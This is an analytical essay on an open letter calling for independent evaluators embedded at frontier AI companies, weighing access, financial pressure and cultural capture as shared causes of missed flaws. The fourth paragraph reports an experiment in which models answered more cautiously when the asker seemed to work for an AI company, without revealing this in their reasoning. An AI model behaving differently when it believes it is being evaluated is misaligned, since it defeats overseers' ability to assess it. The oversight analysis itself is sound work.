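In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators and sets five conditions. The letter does not discuss β, but most of its conditions would weaken a possible cause of several bodies missing the same flaw.

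The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees. Such access would go well beyond the terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors in November, and it would weaken the access cause. In the earlier example, removing that cause completely would lower the probability that all four bodies miss the risk from 3.46% to 2.11%.

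The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations with expertise in different risk areas, and to encourage them to publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of its employees. Different specialisms reduce overlap, and published disagreements would show outsiders which flaws one evaluator found and another missed. Cymek's results suggest that the evaluators should compare conclusions only after each has finished its own work, because a second inspector who sees the first one's findings puts in less effort.

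Other conditions are meant to protect evaluators from financial and legal pressure. A developer should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it or pay it according to what it finds. Evaluators should also have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report. If every outside evaluator depends on a developer's goodwill, fear of losing it could lead them all to avoid the same awkward questions. Several signatories work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including Transluce and FAR.AI, so they have an interest in more embedding, but these conditions would also restrict their own business.

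Better access would not solve every shared problem. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. An embedded evaluator would face the same problem as the developer's staff.

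### The objection that embedding invites capture

Embedding auditors in companies may also create a new common cause of failure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so in his view they can't avoid the problem by staying away from staff.

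A captured evaluator adopts the developer's assumptions and starts to miss some of the same flaws. Suppose embedding removes the access cause but capture makes the universal common cause more frequent. If capture raised the share of flaws hidden from all four bodies from 2% to about 3.4%, it would cancel the whole gain from better access. Nobody knows whether capture is that strong.

The letter's financial safeguards don't prevent friendships, but capture can only affect people who work inside the company. If the regulator weren't captured, the same amount of capture among the other bodies would raise the joint miss probability only from 2.11% to about 2.3%, because the regulator would still catch most of the flaws the others had learned to overlook. This requires a regulator with its own source of information, like the one unaffected by the access cause. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise wants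 embedded evaluation to complement other outside oversight rather than replace it, and also asks companies to give independent researchers broader access.
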